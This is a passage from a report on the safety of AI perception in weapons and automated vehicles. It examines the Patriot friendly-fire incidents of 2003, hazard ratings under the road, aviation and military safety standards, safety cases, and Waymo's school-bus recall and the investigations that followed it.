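Nagy and Miller use the same robots to examine how people and machines work together. They divide failures into three categories: poor recommendations by the system, problems between the system and its operators, and attacks. They list 31 root causes, such as mislabelled data or an operator's excessive trust, and multiply them by 15 weapon functions to get 465 combinations. Their table has only 13 functions, which would give 403 combinations, and some of those functions, such as storage, may involve no network. On the other hand, the count leaves out failures that need two causes at once.

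The next step is to check, for each task, whether a person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. The operator has a screen that shows the robots' state and planned route. The operator can also check the recipient by eye, cancel the delivery, or replace the network with a conventional recognition method.

These controls depend on a working link and enough time. Neither paper tests whether an operator would notice a wrong recipient. An operator who approved every suggestion would prevent no errors, but the function would still formally qualify for a lower category.

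### A study of air and missile defence

Five students at the Naval Postgraduate School analysed software that recommends how to respond to incoming missiles and aircraft. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, divide a response into four steps: sensing the threat, choosing a course of action, engaging the threat, and checking whether it has been destroyed. They sort the possible failures into four types:

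- operational failures, such as a broken launcher
- errors in the learned software or its programming
- attacks by an opponent
- problems between people and the software

One event can have several types of cause. Software may label a friendly aircraft as hostile because of poor training data or because an opponent interfered, and the crew may then fail to notice the mistake.

The team worked through three invented scenarios. In the first, a crew distrusts the software's recommendation about a ballistic missile. In the second, a ship's software misidentifies drones, so the ship could be attacked or could attack something harmless. In the third, software at two levels of command gives conflicting advice. In all three, a recommendation can be right when it appears but outdated by the time the crew acts on it. A power cut would leave the software unusable or force the crew to work manually.

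The proposed controls include time limits for recommendations, at least monthly updates of the data on opposing forces, backups, refresher training for crews, and procedures for when systems disagree. For many failures, however, the only remedy given is proper programming, with no method for achieving it.

Cruz and colleagues rated the overall risk as moderate in the first scenario and high in the other two. They used their own judgement and ran no tests, and their ratings are not always consistent. They rated the probability of the third problem as low in one passage of the report and medium-high in the final ranking. The report's list of failure modes is therefore more useful than its scores.

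### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An older accident shows that a human operator may provide little protection. On 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot classified objects by programmed criteria, so the accident is relevant to human supervision of automatic identification but is not evidence about neural networks.

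The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes that had to coincide. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The aircraft also failed to answer the coded radio query that distinguishes friend from foe, most likely because of a power failure in its transponder. The crew could use the procedure for aircraft with broken transponders only if they knew about the fault, and the cockpit did not necessarily display such failures.

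The Patriot crew also lacked information. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and an incomplete picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

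A person decided to fire, but had almost no evidence apart from the system's own label. Human approval works as an independent check only if the person has other information and enough time to use it. The same applies to the operator of the Navy's hypothetical robots.

*Machine Failing* reports that testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this or included it in the crews' training. About a week and a half after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In that case, several radars working close together had produced false missile tracks. The article attributes the failures largely to a development process in which operators could comment only when the design was almost finished.

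Friendly-fire rates for the Patriot are based on very few events, and sources count them differently. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts two cases of friendly fire, or 18% of the Patriot's engagements, while *Machine Failing* counts three, or 25% of 12 engagements. In the third case, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery, without casualties. Two out of 11 is 18%, so *Machine Failing* may have added this incident to both the friendly-fire count and the total number of engagements.

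### From self-driving cars to weapons

Cummings argues that self-driving cars can show how AI in weapons might fail, because militaries do not openly share their problems. She writes that most AI in weapons still follows written rules, but developers are working to add neural networks. In her account, the car companies had expected missed detections and planning mistakes, but false detections and poor reactions to other people's unexpected behaviour became apparent only on real roads. She concludes that developers who test weapons only in simulation may never discover some of the weapons' failure modes.

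She wants physical test ranges, common international test procedures, and people who certify a system before anyone uses it. She does not call for a ban, since household devices and civil aircraft use much the same AI.

Military systems also need tests outside simulation, because that need does not depend on what the vehicle is for. Keeping track of things that disappear from view is difficult in both settings. Cummings writes that the Cruise car in San Francisco predicted a collision at least seven seconds before it hit the pedestrian, yet sped up, and afterwards did not account for her being underneath. An aircraft's software could similarly lose track of a bus that has driven behind a building and treat the area as empty.

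Her percentages for the California crashes do not apply to weapons, because they depend on other drivers hitting the cars from behind. False detections are also more dangerous in a weapon, which may fire at a phantom target, while a car that reacts to a phantom obstacle brakes, usually with little damage. The cars also faced no opponent, so their record probably overstates how reliable recognition would be in war.

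Cummings also argues that robotaxi companies rely on remote staff, while weapons move too fast for people to supervise them meaningfully. The argument is convincing for a missile in its last seconds of flight. But when an aircraft circles for hours, a person has time to check its reports, as long as the communications link works.

Her way of ranking risk fits recognition networks less well. She plots AI systems by how much harm they could do and by how far they are from being deterministic, that is, from always giving the same output for the same input. A trained recognition network with fixed parameters is largely deterministic. It is unpredictable because it keeps receiving new images, not because its answers are random. The ranking suits generative AI better, but part of her evidence there concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model, and is weak evidence about current models.

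Physical tests can be unrealistic too. *Machine Failing* describes sea trials of the American Aegis air defence system in which threats came only from a predictable area and crews could roughly predict their timing and type. In July 1988, an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. A test range for learned recognition would therefore need a team that tries to defeat the system without announcing how.

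### What outsiders cannot check

A success rate means little without the details of the test. Cruz and colleagues, citing a 2020 article, report that AI helped the US Army detect, track and destroy airborne targets with a 98% success rate in a trial in Arizona. If that means 49 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could be from about 89% to almost 100%. With 980 successes in 1,000, it would be between 97% and 99%. The figure also doesn't show how often the system reported targets that were not there, whether anyone tried to deceive it, or how many of its errors people corrected before counting the result. The same questions apply to any army's or manufacturer's claim about drones that recognise vehicles.

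Official investigations can also leave gaps. The US military's account of the Tornado's loss, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and finds that the Patriot crew followed existing procedures. The British board also found fault with those procedures, the crew's training and the Patriot's criteria. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and was poor at telling friend from foe. The panel's full report is classified, so the measurements behind its conclusions are not public.

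Some of this secrecy is for safety, because a military that published the conditions in which its network fails would help an opponent create them. A carmaker that publishes the same information does not make those conditions more common. Independent evaluators with security clearance could examine the failure data without publishing them, but outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators and could not repeat the tests.

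## What do standards and regulators require?

Standards describe how engineers should develop and assess a product, and regulators decide what companies may sell or operate. Developers of automated cars mainly use four standards, which are voluntary unless a carmaker's contract with a supplier, a law or a permit requires them. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety rules, so NHTSA, the road safety agency, mostly acts once a vehicle is on the road. In Europe, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it.

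| Standard | Subject | What developers of a pedestrian detector have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Protect the detector's chip and program against faults, as far as the risk demands |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Find the conditions that trigger misses and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the network and its data, and monitor the network in use |
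| UL 4600 | Vehicles that drive without a supervising human | Argue in writing, with evidence, that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe |

None of them specifies how many pedestrians a network may miss. Developers have to derive that limit from the risk.

### How the road standards rate a hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers imagine a malfunction in a driving situation and rate it on three scales. Severity runs from 0 (no injuries) to 3 (injuries the victim may not survive), exposure from 1 (a very rare situation) to 4 (a common one), and controllability from 0 (generally controllable) to 3 (hard or impossible to control). Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, and each higher level requires more rigorous development.

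Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) reproduce the standard's lookup table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. If all three ratings are at least 1, their sum determines the result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less gives "QM" (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

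ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. If an event can injure someone and people cannot always control it, developers have to define how much risk is acceptable and show that the remaining risk is lower. This first step does not consider exposure, which is how often the vehicle is in the situation where the event could occur. Developers can choose among several principles for setting the limit, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe as what it replaces, or requiring its benefits to outweigh the risks it adds. They then divide the limit into targets for individual scenarios, which they can test.

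ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a preliminary form that takes less time to produce than a full standard. It supplements the other two ISO standards, and much of it concerns data. Developers have to link every safety requirement for the network to a requirement for the dataset, and vice versa. For example, if the emergency braking system has to detect people in dark clothing at 46 metres at night, the dataset needs enough images of people in those conditions. Developers also have to reapprove a modified network before releasing it.

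### A hazard between two ratings

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a hazard that a team could easily overlook. A car offers hands-off driving on motorways, where it steers while the driver watches the road. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but its software wrongly locates it on the motorway. The car offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something.

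The researchers rate severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each. These ratings add up to 6, which gives the function a QM rating under ISO 26262. An exposure rating of 3 would have raised the sum to 7, and the function would have needed ASIL A. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings require a further risk assessment.

The paper's ISO 26262 analysis also calls the hazard "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for using the feature on suitable roads. This argument is weak. The controllability rating already accounts for what the driver can do, and this driver let go of the wheel because the car had wrongly classified the road as suitable.

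A team that examines only components with an ASIL would miss the network that recognises the road. ISO 21448 covers the hazard, so the gap comes from how companies apply the standards together. The example does not show how dangerous the gap is, because the researchers assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. They are also inconsistent about whether severity and controllability must both be above 0 or only one of them. Requiring both makes more sense, since an event that cannot hurt anyone needs no further analysis.

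They then derive sample requirements for the software that recognises the road, but these don't fit together well. One requires at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications per second, the lowest rate they allow for the software's confidence score, the software makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% limit would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, so only the limit of one false classification has any effect.

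At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The researchers give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of acceptable risk, so no more than one error in 1,000 may lead to such an event. They give no evidence for that ratio. Another requirement makes the car slow to 10 km/h if its estimated position drifts by more than three metres in 30 seconds, which would create a new hazard on a motorway. The researchers present the list only as a proof of concept, but a real team would have to find such conflicts before building the system.

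### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It is the central requirement of UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020. The standard lists topics the case must cover, including machine learning and its data, but leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. An independent assessor must review the case. Developers must also define measurements that would reveal if part of the argument no longer holds once the vehicle is in use.

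For a hypothetical robotaxi, one part of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus has switched off its red lights and folded in its stop arm.
- **Evidence:** The car passed staged tests with a real bus, and the fleet's log contains 6,000 encounters in a row without a violation.
- **Conclusion:** By the zero-failure formula, the car violates the rule in fewer than 1 in 2,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.
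- **Rebuttal:** The log contains only buses that the car recognised.

The rebuttal is serious because the car's own perception system produced the log used as evidence of how well that system works. If the car fails to recognise 1 bus in 200, the log is missing about 30 encounters, and the car may have driven past all 30 buses. The true violation rate could then be ten times the claimed limit.

The company could check the log against an independent record, such as video from cameras on the buses. If the videos show 1,000 encounters and the log contains all of them, the car overlooks fewer than 3 buses in 1,000, again with 95% confidence. Supporting the claimed limit of 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 encounters on video, all of them in the log.

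### Aviation

Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval, and they usually show that their software is safe by following the DO-178C standard. It requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. They can do this for the program that runs a neural network, but not for the network's parameters, because no particular group of parameters implements a requirement such as "detect the runway".

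SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, though a final version may have been published since. The planned first version covers networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change once in service.

The draft requires developers to describe the conditions in which the learned component must work, derive data requirements from them, and show that the data cover those conditions. The limits on distance and roll in the runway-detection study are a simple example. After training and testing the network, developers must show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. After publication, regulators would still have to accept the standard as a way of complying with their rules before developers could use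 it to get approval.

### The US military's safety standard

The Department of Defense published MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general safety standard, in 2012 and amended it in 2023. A successor, version F, was in preparation in 2025. The standard binds a contractor when the contract cites it, in the version cited.

Engineers rate each hazard by severity, from catastrophic (such as a death) through critical and marginal to negligible, and by probability, from frequent to improbable. A catastrophic hazard rated "remote" is a serious risk, and one rated "improbable" is a medium risk. The greater the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

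The standard treats software differently because engineers can rarely determine how likely a software function is to fail. They rate how much control the software has, and combine this with the severity to decide how thoroughly to check it. For the thermal camera network that labels vehicles, where a wrong label could lead to deaths, the result depends on how people use it:

| Use of the network's label | Control category | Required checks |
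|---|---|---|
| Weapon fires, and nobody can intervene | 1, autonomous | Requirements, architecture, design, code and in-depth tests |
| Weapon fires unless an independent safeguard stops it in time | 2, semi-autonomous | The same as for category 1 |
| Weapon cannot fire until a person completes the command, with independent safeguards | 3, redundant fault-tolerant | The same without the code |
| Analyst uses the label as one source of information | 4, influential | Requirements, architecture and in-depth tests |

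For a catastrophic hazard, giving a person the chance to stop the weapon does not reduce the required checks, but if a person must complete the command, the code no longer has to be analyzed. The Navy-funded researchers relied on this kind of reduced autonomy. However, the category describes the design on paper, whether or not the person has more information than the Patriot crew had in 2003.

### Testing and approving learned military systems

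The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. Developers get training, validation and test data, but testers also need an independent dataset that developers never see. This dataset must share no examples with the other sets and must include unfamiliar conditions. It should also grow over time.

Withholding an independent test set prevents developers from tuning a network to the final test, but this is hard to do when data are scarce. If only 30 real images of a vehicle exist and the testers withhold 15, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence) even if the network classifies all 15 correctly. With all 30 images, the same limit would be just under 10%. The manual also allows synthetic images in the independent set.

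The manual requires testing the network inside the complete system, while testing it on its own is optional. Testers must examine the consequences of errors and consider whether compressing the network for the vehicle's computer has changed its behaviour. Testing must continue after the system enters service. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which networks learn from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. Each programme's own requirements define the required performance.

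A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), gives advice on testing during development. It acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output and developers keep changing the system. It recommends involving testers from the start and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs where possible. It treats AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software, which would put the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles outside its scope. The scope therefore doesn't reliably indicate which identification systems are dangerous.

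The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. Developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent who takes countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop the attack or get operator input before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some, such as certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work.

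### Reports, investigations and recalls

Once automated cars are in use, NHTSA relies partly on crash reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order 2021-01. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo informed the agency the same day, filed the required report five days later, and described the child's injuries as minor.

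The order covers crashes, so it misses dangerous manoeuvres in which nobody is hit. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation on 17 October 2025 because of media reports, according to the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations.

An investigation may lead to a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. The company may also have to restrict its service in the meantime. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. Waymo (2026) told NHTSA that it decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the cars on 16 June and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. The nine days between the first updates and the return to freeways left little time for road tests,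 so the evidence for the update presumably came mostly from simulation and recorded drives.

### How an update created the school-bus defect

The school-bus defect also began with a software update. Waymo's cars had long had a function that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, this function caused no problem around stopped buses until a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

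Testing the new prediction software alone might not have revealed this problem, because the predictions could have been more accurate on average and still have activated an old function at the wrong moment. After an update, engineers therefore have to identify every function that uses the changed output and repeat the hazard analysis and tests for each one.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. Waymo's safety board then considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and on 2 December it decided to issue a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all from before the update was complete, and of no collisions.

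### Did the correction work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. NHTSA wrote in the opening document, RQ26006, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The agency also wants to find the causes of these later incidents, but opening a query does not mean it has concluded that the remedy failed.

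The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Knowing that a majority of the incidents came after the correction reveals little about how much it helped, because the two periods differ so much in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete. Up to a year of driving followed, including perhaps eight months of school. If there were 20 incidents in the two months and 24 in the eight, 55% would have happened after the correction, even though the monthly rate had dropped from 10 to 3. The actual counts could confirm or rule out such a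 drop, but NHTSA marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the document, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). School districts may also have searched their videos more carefully after the first news reports, which would raise the later count.

Even a large drop would leave a problem, because Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

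### Perception or driving behaviour?

One of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause from the recalled defect. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it.

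The correction could have worked as intended without preventing this, because the car moved after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The software may have sent the agent a question because the network was unsure about the signals. A strobing light is dark in some camera frames, so a network that judges single frames may treat it as switched off. In that case, the network needs better training data or should combine several frames. Alternatively, the network may have recognised the signals and the software asked for confirmation anyway. If so, the software should not let one remote answer override them.

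Other Waymo cases are about as hard to classify:

| Case | Public account | Where the error probably arose |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled school-bus defect | Car slowed or stopped for the bus, then concluded that it was blocking it | Prediction and planning |
| Incident that prompted the first investigation | Car came from a side street on the bus's right and drove around its front | Unclear, because the bus may have hidden the stop arm on its left side |
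| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Car stopped, asked for help and received a wrong answer | Remote assistance, possibly after uncertain perception |
| Closed construction zones | Car could enter them and continue at speed | Possibly both perception and planning |

The account of the side-street incident comes from a letter NHTSA sent to Waymo. In the construction-zone recall, NHTSA describes an update that makes the car detect such zones and avoid entering them, which suggests but does not prove a perception problem. In the flooded-road recall, by contrast, the car had detected the water but still drove on.

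Waymo's recall report for the school-bus defect states that the sensors remained fully functional. That rules out a broken camera, but a network can still misinterpret a good image. The cars first slowed or stopped for the bus, which is stronger evidence against a perception error because they would be unlikely to do that without detecting it. The classification also depends partly on how perception is defined. If perception ends with the object list, a wrong prediction about the bus is a planning error, but a company that counts prediction as part of perception would call it a perception error.

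The cars' recordings could settle most of these cases. For each incident, investigators would need to know whether the object list contained the bus, whether it showed the stop arm as extended, and when the planner decided to move. NHTSA can demand this information from Waymo, but Waymo can ask the agency to keep it confidential.
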